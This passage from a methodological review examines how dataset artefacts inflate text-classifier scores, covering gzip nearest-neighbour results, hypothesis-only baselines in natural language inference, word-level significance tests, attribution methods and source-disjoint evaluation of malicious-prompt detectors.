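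The artificial data again had a core feature, noise, and a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time. The discriminative network learned a nearly straight boundary based on the core feature, while MADE learned a distorted one that favoured items whose cue matched the label. MADE failed when Kasa and colleagues removed the cue from the test data. It had lower overall and worst-group accuracy than the discriminative network at every training-set size, and adding noise features brought it close to chance. A pair of small transformers gave similar results.

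This design controls size and training procedure well, but it may put the generative model at a disadvantage. MADE describes each feature with a single bell curve, given the label and the earlier features, but within a class the cue's values form two clusters, a large one from aligned items and a small one from conflict items. Fitting one bell curve to two clusters also doubled the cue's weight in the LDA calculation. A language model does not have this limitation, because it assigns a separate probability to every possible next token, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to text.

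Kasa and colleagues also tested text classifiers, but did not match the models' architectures. In one experiment, they used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rewrite sentences from SST-2, a film-review dataset, in either Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English. In the most extreme version, 90% of the positive training sentences were in slang and 90% of the negative ones were in Shakespearean English. The test sentences had randomly assigned styles.

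With this training set, a generative classifier built on GPT-2 had a worst-group accuracy near zero, compared with about 27% for BERT. The gap grew steadily as the link between style and label became stronger. The paper reports an overall accuracy of about 90% for both models, but this figure can't come from the test with random styles, because a model that gets almost everything wrong in one of four groups of similar size can't have an overall accuracy much above 75%.

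Kasa and colleagues point out that BERT and GPT-2 differ in size (about 110 million and 137 million parameters), in pretraining and in how they process text. BERT uses the words on both sides of each word, while GPT-2 uses only those before it. Because of these differences, and because the text experiments used a single random seed, the experiments can't separate the effect of the generative method from that of the model or of chance.

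### The disagreement on CivilComments

Both studies used CivilComments, and their results conflict. Both also tested a model that learns to predict the whole comment and then its label, but it classifies a comment by predicting the label directly.

| Study | Model | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Discriminative encoder | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Label after the text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
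| Li and colleagues | Label before the text (generative) | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues | BERT, large, not pretrained | 91.9% | 42.2% |
| Kasa and colleagues | GPT-2, large, label after the text | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| Kasa and colleagues | GPT-2, large, label before the text (generative) | 90.0% | 36.7% |

The last two models in each study make the most informative comparison because they share an architecture and size. Moving the label to the front raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points in the experiment by Li and colleagues but lowered it by 17 points in the one by Kasa and colleagues. The differences between BERT and GPT-2 therefore can't explain why the two studies disagree.

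One possible explanation is that some models label comments toxic more readily than others. Only about 11% of the comments are toxic, so a model that labels every comment non-toxic has an accuracy of about 89% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. The smallest generative model in Kasa and colleagues' study, with 3.3 million parameters, had these scores.

A model that labels more comments toxic will catch more of the toxic comments about every identity, but it will also raise more false alarms. If it does worst on toxic comments, its worst-group accuracy will rise even if it relies on identity words as much as before. Li and colleagues' generative model may have gained this way. Its overall accuracy was below 89%, and the rule they describe for text chooses the label that makes the comment most probable, without allowing for how rare toxic comments are. Comparing the models when both label the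 same share of comments toxic would help settle this.

The evidence so far doesn't support a general claim that generative text classifiers avoid shortcuts. It also doesn't establish that they are worse, because the best-controlled experiment with results against them used artificial numbers and the two studies of CivilComments disagree.

### Compression and nearest neighbours

In July 2023, a very simple classifier attracted wide attention because it seemed to beat BERT. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, used gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, to measure how similar two texts are. A compressor saves space by storing repeated material only once. If two texts share many words and phrases, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. The distance between texts x and y is

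NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

where C is the compressed length and xy is the two texts joined together. For example, suppose two texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately. If they compress to 150 bytes together, the distance is 50/120 ≈ 0.42. If they have little in common and compress to 210 bytes together, it is 0.92.

A nearest-neighbour classifier then gives each new text the most common label among the k closest training texts. Jiang and colleagues reported that this method was more accurate than BERT on five datasets unlike BERT's pretraining text. Four were in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi, Filipino and Swahili, and the fifth was Chinese news written in the Latin alphabet.

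Two faults affected these results. The first was that the training and test items in the Filipino dataset, DengueFilipino, were identical. A user named selfhwa raised the problem on the dataset's web page, in *Test data split maybe wrong?*, and the maintainers found and fixed the cause, a bug in the program that loads the data.

Identical items are an extreme case of duplication, and they suit a nearest-neighbour classifier especially well because the closest training text to each test text is its own copy, which has the right label. In *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, Opitz (2023) found that gzip scored 99.9% on this dataset with k = 1, while BERT scored 97.9%. BERT could also have memorised the test items during training, but only by adjusting its weights, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier stores every training text.

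The second fault was in the scoring, not the data. Jiang and colleagues mainly used k = 2. If the two nearest texts have different labels, the vote is tied and the classifier must choose one. The program instead counted the answer as correct if either label was right. In effect, gzip was scored on two predictions for these items and BERT on one. Sinai (2023), in *gzip knn*, credits Ken Schutte with raising the problem and adds that the error was hard to see because the program mixed prediction with scoring.

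### The corrected gzip scores

Opitz corrected the scores in two ways. One was to use only the nearest text (k = 1), so that no ties occur. The other was to keep k = 2 and calculate the expected accuracy if the classifier breaks ties at random. A random choice between two labels, one of them right, is correct half the time, so

expected accuracy = (O + P) / 2

where O is the optimistic score, which counts all such ties as correct, and P is the pessimistic score, which counts them all as wrong.

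| Dataset | gzip, original scoring | gzip, k = 2, random ties | gzip, k = 1 | BERT | Linear model on word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1% | 82.8% | 83.5% | 83.8% | 88.9% |
| Kirundi news | 90.5% | 80.7% | 85.8% | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| Swahili news | 92.7% | 84.2% | 85.0% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| Mean of seven datasets | 82.0% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% |

The mean includes four English datasets and excludes DengueFilipino because of its identical items. On the Kinyarwanda data, the formula implies a pessimistic score of 76.5%, so for about one test item in eight, exactly one of the two neighbours had the right label. The original scoring counted these items as correct.

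With the corrected scores, BERT is ahead of gzip on all three African-language datasets. With k = 1, its lead on the Kinyarwanda data is only 0.3 points, which is too small to show which method is better with about 4,300 test items. Opitz did not recalculate the result for the full Chinese dataset, where the reported scores were 97.5% for gzip and 95.2% for BERT.

The linear model on word counts beat BERT on all three African-language datasets, by 5 points on the Kinyarwanda one, and nearly matched it on average, so the correction does not show that BERT is better than simple models in general. Opitz also replaced the gzip distance with a simple measure of how many words two texts share. With ties broken at random, this measure did better than gzip on average, so compression added little beyond word overlap.

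Jiang and colleagues also claimed a large advantage for gzip when only five labelled examples per class were available. The correction reduces that advantage considerably. On the Kirundi data, for example, they reported 54.1% for gzip and 38.6% for BERT, but gzip's corrected score is 35.0% with k = 1. Gzip still leads BERT by 10 points on the Kinyarwanda data and by 3 on the Swahili data. The linear model beats both methods on all three datasets.

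### Whether matched and shifted scores rise together

Any general rule about which models gain most should be visible in studies that test many models on both matched and shifted data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 trained models this way in *Accuracy on the Line*. They plotted each model's accuracy on matched data against its accuracy on shifted data, after a transformation that spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. On most shifts, the models fell close to a rising straight line. The line accounted for at least 94% of the variation in nine of the ten main comparisons.

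Nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and logistic regression fell on the same line as large neural networks, and changing the amount of training data or the length of training only moved a model along that line. Models with similar matched accuracy had similar accuracy under these shifts, whatever their type, and a better score on the benchmark usually meant a better score elsewhere.

But all of these tasks involved images, and the trend had exceptions. In one, Camelyon17, a model has to recognise tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models that scored 95% on the hospitals in their training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Hospitals stain and scan their samples differently, much as publishers have different house styles.

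Teney and colleagues found that the relationship can even be inverse. They took networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the final layer for between one and ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, versions with higher accuracy on the training hospitals tended to have lower accuracy on the new hospital. The pattern was much clearer when they used a method designed to produce varied classifiers. Researchers can miss it if they train every model for the same number of passes, or plot models from different pretraining runs together.

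They found inverse patterns, some of them slight, in four of five other datasets. Two of the four contain text. One consists of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, which a small version of BERT had to assign to 172 subject categories. The shifted test set came from a different period, and the versions of the model with the highest matched accuracy did not have the highest shifted accuracy. The other is CivilComments, where the trade-off was clear when they fine-tuned the whole model but minimal when they trained only a linear classifier on its activations.

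The two sets of findings are compatible. Teney and colleagues suggest that matched and shifted scores rise together under mild shifts but can move in opposite directions under severe ones, when many useful features become misleading. This agrees with the crossing-point calculation, in which two models swap ranks only if the share of aligned items falls far enough. Teney and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how often the scores move in opposite directions. Their evidence comes mostly from different versions of the same model, so it doesn't show which kinds of model gain most.

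### Model size

The CivilComments results of Kasa and colleagues do not fit the idea, which the ISOT result might suggest, that larger models gain more from artefacts because they can learn them more thoroughly. They trained BERT from scratch in three sizes, and its worst-group accuracy was 38.1% with 3.3 million parameters, 43.3% with 30 million and 42.2% with 120 million. Overall accuracy stayed within half a point of 91.7%. If the larger versions had relied more on identity words, their worst-group accuracy would probably have fallen.

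In natural language inference, the stronger model sometimes relied less on artefacts. Gururangan and colleagues retested three models, and the best, DIIN, had a smaller gap between easy and hard items than the weakest, DAM. RoBERTa-large also did much better than the smaller BERT on HANS, where word overlap is misleading.

Simple models don't reliably gain less from artefacts either. A linear model held up better than DistilBERT when ISOT's topics changed, but it did no better on LIAR. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which is even simpler because it needs no training, gained most from DengueFilipino's identical items. Neither large nor simple models always gain most, because the gain depends on which cues the dataset contains and whether the model can detect and use them. Researchers therefore have to measure it separately for each comparison.

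## Finding artefacts before comparing models

Researchers need to know which cues a dataset contains before they can measure how much each model gains from an artefact. They also have to distinguish three claims: that a cue exists, that a particular model uses it, and that it changes the models' ranking. The methods that take the least work use only the dataset, so they can show only that a cue exists.

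### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline, such as the fastText model trained only on SNLI's hypotheses, tests whether one part of the input contains cues to the label. If the label is supposed to depend on how two texts relate, either text alone should reveal little about it. If a classifier trained on one text is much more accurate than one that always chooses the most common label, that suggests the text contains a cue. The check requires one training run and no new labels.

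Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran this check on ten NLI datasets by training InferSent, a neural network that normally reads both sentences, on the hypotheses alone. For some of the datasets, workers had written hypotheses to fit a given label. For others, people had labelled existing sentence pairs, or researchers had converted a dataset made for another task, such as working out what a pronoun refers to.

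| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Labelled pairs | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written to fit a label | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Written to fit a label | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Converted | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | Converted | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| JOCI | Paired, then labelled | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | Paired, then labelled | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
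| SICK | Paired, then labelled | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Paired, then labelled | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Add-one RTE | Paired, then labelled | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Converted | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The baseline did better than always predicting the most common label on six datasets. On SPR, it beat the best published result, 80.6%. On the other four datasets, the network learned to give every item the same label. These are the four smallest datasets, so the network may have missed a cue because it had too little training data. A simpler model or a pretrained one might have found it.

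A high score needs interpreting too, because general knowledge is sometimes enough to judge a hypothesis, as Poliak and colleagues point out. For example, SciTail includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which a well-informed reader would accept without a premise. The designers may not have intended models to use such knowledge, but using it is different from noticing that workers often write "sleeping".

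### Cues that a partial-input baseline misses

A low score from a model given only part of the input doesn't show that a dataset is free of artefacts, because a cue may be visible only when the parts are together. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two versions of SNLI to show this. In one, they copied each hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A model given only the hypotheses can do no better than chance, since each one occurs with all three labels, but a model that also gets the premises can score 100% without any inference.

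A premise-only baseline would expose that trick, so the other version encodes the label in the combination of both sentences. Each premise gets one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis gets one of B, D and F. After A, for example, B means entailment, D neutral and F contradiction, while after C they mean contradiction, entailment and neutral, respectively. Each pair of code words determines the label, though neither word predicts it alone.

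Feng and colleagues then looked for such cues in the real SNLI. BERT labelled 70.1% of test items correctly from the hypothesis alone and 74.6% when it was also given the premise's last noun. Adding this noun therefore fixed 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. For instance, given the noun "camera", BERT correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because children in captions that mention a camera are usually smiling at it.

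They regard the extra noun as useless to a human reader, which seems too strong. In another of their examples, the noun "train", from a caption about a toy train, gives some support to the hypothesis that a boy is playing with toys. Part of the gain may therefore be legitimate. The word-overlap rules that HANS tests are a clearer example of a cue that these baselines miss, since overlap can't be seen in either sentence alone.

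### Metadata and small samples

A metadata-only baseline classifies each item using the information recorded about it, but not its text. *Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) applies one to a benchmark for classifying stretches of conversation as harmful, productive or neutral. The baseline reached a macro-F1 of 0.9946 using fields such as the source dataset, the origin of the label and the template family.

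Such a score means that the way the dataset was built nearly determines the label, but a text classifier may be unable to exploit this if it can't infer the fields from the text. The audit therefore trained another model on single words and pairs of adjacent words, and it still scored above 0.92. Some of that score may be legitimate, since harmful replies presumably differ in wording from helpful ones.

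A metadata baseline can also score well below the full model even when the full model ignores the evidence. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, constructed a version of the question-answering dataset HotpotQA on which the baseline reached only 64% of the full model's accuracy. Yet giving every question another question's evidence made no difference to the full model, so it wasn't using the evidence. Shao found no existing benchmark that behaves this way.

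Another quick check is to train a simple model on a few hundred items. A high score, like the one on ISOT, is suspicious if the task should be hard. But some tasks are easy, so the check depends on how well the researcher can judge the task's difficulty. Small samples can also miss rare cues. A name that occurs in one review in a thousand would probably be missing from a sample of 500.

### Testing every word

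Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information to look for the words responsible for a baseline's accuracy, since the accuracy alone does not identify them. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposed a significance test instead, on the premise that no single word should predict the label in a task requiring full understanding of language. Even "amazing" can occur in a negative review, through negation or sarcasm, so a competent reader always considers the context.

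If the premise holds and the labels are equally common, every word should occur equally often with each label. For one word and one label, the test statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with the label, and p₀ is the expected share, which is 1/2 for two labels and 1/3 for three. The statistic measures how many standard errors separate the observed share from the expected one.

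In a third of SNLI's training data, "sleeping" occurs 1,747 times, 84% of them in contradictions. The standard error is √(0.222/1,747) ≈ 0.0113, so z ≈ (0.84 − 0.333)/0.0113 ≈ 45. For "nobody", which occurs 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions, z is about 31. "Nobody" is the better predictor and comes first in a ranking by mutual information, but "sleeping" has the higher z because it occurs three times as often, which makes the evidence of bias stronger.

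Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, and some would have looked significant by chance, so they used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level, here 0.01, by the number of words. A word then needs a z of about 5 to count as significant. In SNLI, this means that at least 57% of a word's occurrences must have the same label if it occurs 100 times, but only 36% if it occurs 10,000 times.

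This is why larger datasets contain more detectable bias. Gardner and colleagues imagine a worker who draws items from an unbiased source with two labels. Whenever an item contains a certain word and has the negative label, the worker rejects it with probability r and draws again. For every positive item with the word that survives, 1 − r negative ones do, so the share of positive items among those with the word is

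1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0.1, this is 52.6%, however much data the worker produces. But z grows with the square root of n, from about 0.5 after 100 occurrences to 5.3 after 10,000. Mild habits that are undetectable in a small dataset become statistically significant in a large one, even though the workers are no more biased.

In SNLI, the test flagged far more words than earlier analyses had, including "for" and "to" in neutral items and "there" and "near" in entailed ones. To find out whether such words affect a model, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT) fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher with the high-z words. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that single words are unnatural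 inputs and that the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

The test can find a significant bias that is too small to matter, since a word that has one label 36% of the time instead of 33% barely helps a classifier. It also assumes that occurrences of a word are independent, but one worker may write dozens of hypotheses with the same favourite word, so some z values are probably too high. Because it tests single words, it misses length, formatting and cues made of several words. For example, the code words of Feng and colleagues would each have a z near zero.

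### Words that should predict the label

The premise is hardest to accept for sentiment analysis, where a word like "amazing" is legitimate evidence of the label. Gardner and colleagues agree that anyone who only wants accurate labels for film reviews should use such evidence, but they object to it in a test of whether a machine understands how people express sentiment. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a benchmark should measure labelling accuracy or understanding.

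Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that some correlations between words and labels are worse than others. Suppose the reviewers in a collection like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they are much less likely to use "amazing" as a complaint. A classifier that relies on "pizza" is therefore more likely to fail on new data than one that relies on "amazing".

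He also shows that a dataset could rarely satisfy the premise. In his toy language, each sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. For neither the verb nor the adjective to predict sentiment, exactly half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones must contain a negation. "Wasn't disappointing" would have to be as common as "was great", and no ordinary collection of reviews is like that. In a collection balanced this way, no single word would predict the label, but changing the verb or the adjective could still reverse it.

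Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the task has to decide which correlations are a threat. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly separates features that the label depends on from features that merely accompany it, and argues that the first kind is more common in language tasks. The z-test is best used to list features for a person to sort. "Sleeping" in SNLI and "superb" in film reviews may both be near the top of such a list, but only "sleeping" is an artefact.

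### From a cue in the data to a model that uses it

A model given the whole input may not rely on a cue that a partial-input baseline has found. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this on 600 edited items, half of them from SNLI. They chose items that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. For example, for the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they changed the setting in the premise from a green field to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment.

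A model that relied only on cues in the hypothesis would keep giving the old label and get most of these items wrong. RoBERTa trained on both sentences averaged 91% on the ordinary SNLI test set and 73% on the edited items, so it was using the premise much of the time. A bag-of-words model given both sentences scored 16% on the edited items.

Srikanth and Rudinger write that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but in their own results RoBERTa got only 42% right when the edit changed the label from neutral to entailment. It got 90% right when the edit changed the label from contradiction to entailment. Each figure comes from 50 items, so the margin of error is wide, but not wide enough to explain the difference. The model may have been following cues in the neutral hypotheses, or the neutral-to-entailment edits may have produced harder items.

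Writing edits by hand limits the size of such a test. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) instead replaced each premise with one from a randomly chosen item, which nearly always makes "neutral" the right label in the datasets they used. They counted how often a model dropped its original answer of entailment or contradiction. On MultiNLI, fine-tuned models did so in 47% to 82% of cases. On RTE, a smaller NLI dataset, every model that had learned the task did so at least 97% of the time.

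The accuracy of the partial-input baseline predicted these results poorly. Most models used the whole input when the baseline scored less than 10 points above always guessing the most common label, but only some did when the gap was larger. On the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD2.0, the baseline was very strong, yet the full-input models changed their answers in at least about 98% of cases.

A model that relies on word overlap will still do well on this test, because two random sentences share few words. The test also doesn't suit every dataset. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI after finding that "neutral" was correct in only 70% of 50 cases when the premise was random. Many SNLI captions are about a man, a woman or a boy, so readers take two unrelated sentences to be about the same person.

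The result of an intervention also depends on the model tested. When Shao shuffled SNLI's premises among the items, BERT lost 37 points of accuracy, but a logistic regression on word counts lost none because it had never learned to relate the two sentences. Testing only the simpler model could wrongly suggest that the labels don't depend on the premises. Researchers who want to know whether a cue affects a comparison should run the intervention on the models they are comparing.

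The intervention is easier if the cue is a field the model can see, such as a quality score beside each possible answer. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) recommends removing the field, moving it to a wrong answer, and attaching it to every answer, keeping the question unchanged each time.

### Tracing predictions to words and training items

To use the interventions above, researchers must already suspect a particular cue. Attribution methods can suggest one. For a trained model and a single item, they score each word by its influence on the prediction. Words that score highly across many items but have nothing to do with the task may be artefacts.

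Word-importance scores are approximations, and different methods can give completely different scores. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four common methods ranking the name "Eastwood" anywhere from the most important word to the least, for the same film review and BERT model.

To find out which methods for ranking words by importance to trust, the researchers added items with shortcuts, artificial tokens that determined the label. They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text in order. Some shortcuts were a single token, and others needed two tokens together or in a certain order. The models scored nearly 100% on test items where only the planted tokens gave the label, while models trained without those tokens scored 50%. The planted tokens therefore had to be the most important words, and a good method should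 rank them first.

The best method for BERT measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in each word's vector, an approach other researchers had dismissed as too simple. Its precision, the share of top-ranked words that were planted tokens, was at least 0.99 in seven of nine tests. With the LSTM, its precision was only about 0.5 in six of the nine. A variant that multiplies the response by the word's vector found all the single-token shortcuts in the LSTM but only 29% to 59% of them in BERT. Bastings and colleagues trained each model once, so the exact figures may vary. Because performance depended so much on the model, it makes sense to plant a known cue in one's own model and check that the method can find it.

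Highlighted words help less when the cue is a relation, such as the word overlap in HANS, because they do not show that the overlap affects the prediction. A list of the training items that a model treats as similar can be more informative. Feng and colleagues retrieved the nearest training items in BERT's internal representation for the hypothesis about the crying boy. With "camera" added, the nearest items were contradictions about crying children whose premises also ended in "camera", whereas without it they were entailments about crying boys. A person still has to notice what the retrieved items have in common, and similarity doesn't prove that those items caused the prediction.

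### Automatic discovery with a language model

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automate most of the search. They show a language model batches of training items without labels and ask it for surface patterns. The model writes each pattern, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word", as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any item. After another model has checked the code, they run every pattern on a sample of 5,000 items and keep the patterns that are associated with a label in each of two separate parts of the sample.

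The next stage tests whether a classifier uses the patterns. A language model edits items to remove a pattern while preserving the correct label. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure how far the classifier's probability for the label associated with that pattern falls. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had preserved the correct label.

On MultiNLI, the language model generated 625 patterns. Removing faulty and redundant ones left 172, and the statistical stage selected ten of these. BERT used nine of the ten and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same in all three training runs. Both models relied on word overlap. Removing an overlap of more than two words, for example, lowered the probability of entailment by 15 points on average. The three patterns that affected only BERT all involve negation or words such as "always" and "never", so artefacts of this kind could inflate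 BERT's score more than RoBERTa's.

By the paper's criteria, neither model uses the pattern with the strongest association, which combines a word such as "always" in the premise with one such as "never" in the hypothesis. But the evidence doesn't show that the models ignore it. Removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.4 points on average, well over the 3-point minimum. It presumably failed the significance test because it occurs in only 1% of contradictions.

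On two sentiment datasets, the selected patterns were lists of words such as "superb" and "stupid", and removing them had almost no effect on BERT in any of the 13 cases with enough data to test. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as confirmation that the method works, because sentiment words are central to the task and not a shortcut. But an edit that removes "superb" and preserves the opinion has to leave some other praise in the review. The result therefore shows that BERT does not depend on these particular words, but it is weak evidence that the method can separate legitimate words from artefacts.

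On CivilComments, the method succeeded in finding patterns that covered six of the dataset's eight identity groups without using the identity labels, but it did not separate artefacts from genuine evidence. It listed insults such as "idiot" as a shortcut to the label "toxic", with the largest effect of any pattern. Insults are good evidence that a comment is toxic, so a person still has to sort the list, as Eisenstein argued.

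This approach misses patterns that nobody can write as a short piece of code, including topic and the diffuse house style that separates ISOT's publishers. The measured effects are also upper limits, because an edit often removes several patterns at once. Still, the patterns seem to affect how models behave on other data. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT with a method that discounts what the verified patterns can predict alone, its accuracy on HANS rose from 52% to 65%.

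### Whether the cue changes the ranking

A model's rank may stay the same even when the model relies on a cue. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tests all three claims on benchmarks in which a classifier reads the log of an AI agent's work and picks the step that caused the agent to fail. In one set of 311 logs, called ALFAgent, the benchmark's makers inserted an error at one step, and as a side effect the agent's written reasoning stops after that step. Choosing the last step with reasoning gives the right answer for 310 of the 311 logs (99.7%), while GPT-4.1, prompted with the full log, is right for 58.8%.

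To see which models used this cue, Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning and left the error where it was. GPT-4.1's score fell by 4 points. Four models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels had each scored at least 99.7% before this change. The two with 1.5 billion parameters lost 98 and 99 points, and the two with 8 billion lost 36 and 31.

All four models had been far ahead of GPT-4.1. After the change, the small models were almost always wrong and fell far behind it, but the larger ones still led, with about 64% and 69% to GPT-4.1's 55%. So the cue explains the small models' rank but only part of the larger models' lead. The rest could come from another cue in the wording of the faulty step, since a word-count classifier that read each step in isolation found the error in every log.

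In AFTraj, another of the benchmarks, 66.3% of the failures come from inserted errors and the rest are natural. A linear probe on the activations of the language model Qwen3-8B came first with 62.0%, ahead of a prompted DeepSeek V4 Pro with 60.7%. The probe scored higher on inserted errors (77.8% against 63.9%) but much lower on natural ones (30.9% against 54.5%), so it leads only when inserted errors make up more than 63.0% of the test set. All the coding failures are inserted and most of the natural ones come from other kinds of task, so Xu and Gao can't say whether the insertion or the subject matter explains the difference.

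## Splitting the data so that the cue stops working

A random split puts the same cues in both the training and test sets. Researchers who know or suspect where a cue comes from can split the same items differently, so that the cue no longer helps on the test set. How much they can learn from the new scores depends on what else the new split changes.

### Holding out one dataset at a time

In a source-disjoint split, no source supplies both training and test items, so features that merely identify a source should no longer help. If a benchmark combines several datasets, each can be the test set in turn while the classifier trains on all the others. Fomin applied this procedure, called leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, to classifiers that detect malicious prompts.

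The benchmark combines 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 rounds of training and testing. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had a ROC-AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. The chance that the probe ranks a random benign prompt above a random malicious one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

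Probes on three other language models also lost accuracy.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model suggest nearly 17. The Llama probe comes last in cross-validation but second on held-out datasets, well ahead of both Qwen probes. Fomin chose each model's layer by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, so those scores are probably slightly too high.

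Results varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The Llama probe's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. On a third, it detected 98.9% of the attacks without having trained on that dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

### What else changes with the source

A new source usually differs from the old ones in topic, text length and class balance as well as cues, so the cue can't be assumed to explain the whole drop in accuracy. For example, the probe may do badly on a held-out dataset because no other dataset contains that kind of attack. Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on the two datasets of directly harmful requests was 71.1% when only the dataset being tested was held out and 44.6% when both were. The further drop could come from having no relevant training examples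 or from losing cues that the two datasets share.

Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so in cross-validation any feature that identifies one of these datasets also gives the label. AUC can't be calculated for a dataset with one class. Accuracy can, but on a malicious dataset it is recall, and on a benign one it is one minus the false-alarm rate. Lowering the cutoff would raise accuracy on the malicious datasets and reduce it on the benign ones without changing how the probe ranks the prompts.

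Fomin therefore pooled the predictions from all 17 rounds and calculated one AUC. But each round trained a separate classifier, and their scores may not be on the same scale. The best cutoff was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another, so part of the fall in pooled AUC may reflect poor calibration. Single-class datasets don't fully explain the lower held-out scores, because the average gap between cross-validation and held-out scores was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both classes.

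Class balance can make a classifier's scores collapse on a new split even if the classifier had learned nothing useful. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) compares a random split with one that puts different publishers in the training and test sets. It reports that a text-only classifier had an accuracy of 79.45% and an F1 of 88.54% on the random split, but an accuracy of 20.54% and an F1 of zero on the split by publisher. The paper interprets this as a failure to generalise to new sources.

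The two accuracies add up to almost exactly 100%. If 79.45% of the test articles are propaganda, a rule that labels every article propaganda gets the first pair of scores, and one that labels every article reliable gets the second. The classifier had apparently learned to give every article the same label, propaganda in the first case and reliable in the second. Reporting the score of a constant label next to each result would have made this obvious. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* uses prior matching, which restores the class proportions but doesn't correct for topic or length.

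### Classifiers that name the dataset

Training a classifier to predict the source of each item can show whether a benchmark's sources could act as cues. Fomin did this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's activations into a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A logistic regression on these features identified the correct dataset for 96.6% of prompts, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Logistic regression on the original activations scored 89.1%.

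This shows that information about the source is available, but not that a detector of malicious prompts uses it, and the same is true of the experiment in which Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels of news sites. Some of that information is legitimate, since datasets of different attacks should differ. To look for overlap between the source information and the malicious-prompt probe, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best separate the datasets. They contained 9.2% of the probe's weight, whereas 16 random directions would contain about 0.4%.

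### Coefficient retention

Holding out datasets also makes it possible to look for individual features that depend on one of them. Suppose feature j has the coefficient wⱼ in a linear classifier trained on every dataset, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ when dataset i is left out. Fomin defines the feature's retention as

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

A retention near 1 means that the classifier gives the feature about the same weight, or more, no matter which dataset is left out. If a coefficient of 2.0 falls to 0.2 without one particular dataset, the retention is 0.1, even if the coefficient barely changes in the other rounds. A negative retention means that the coefficient changes sign.

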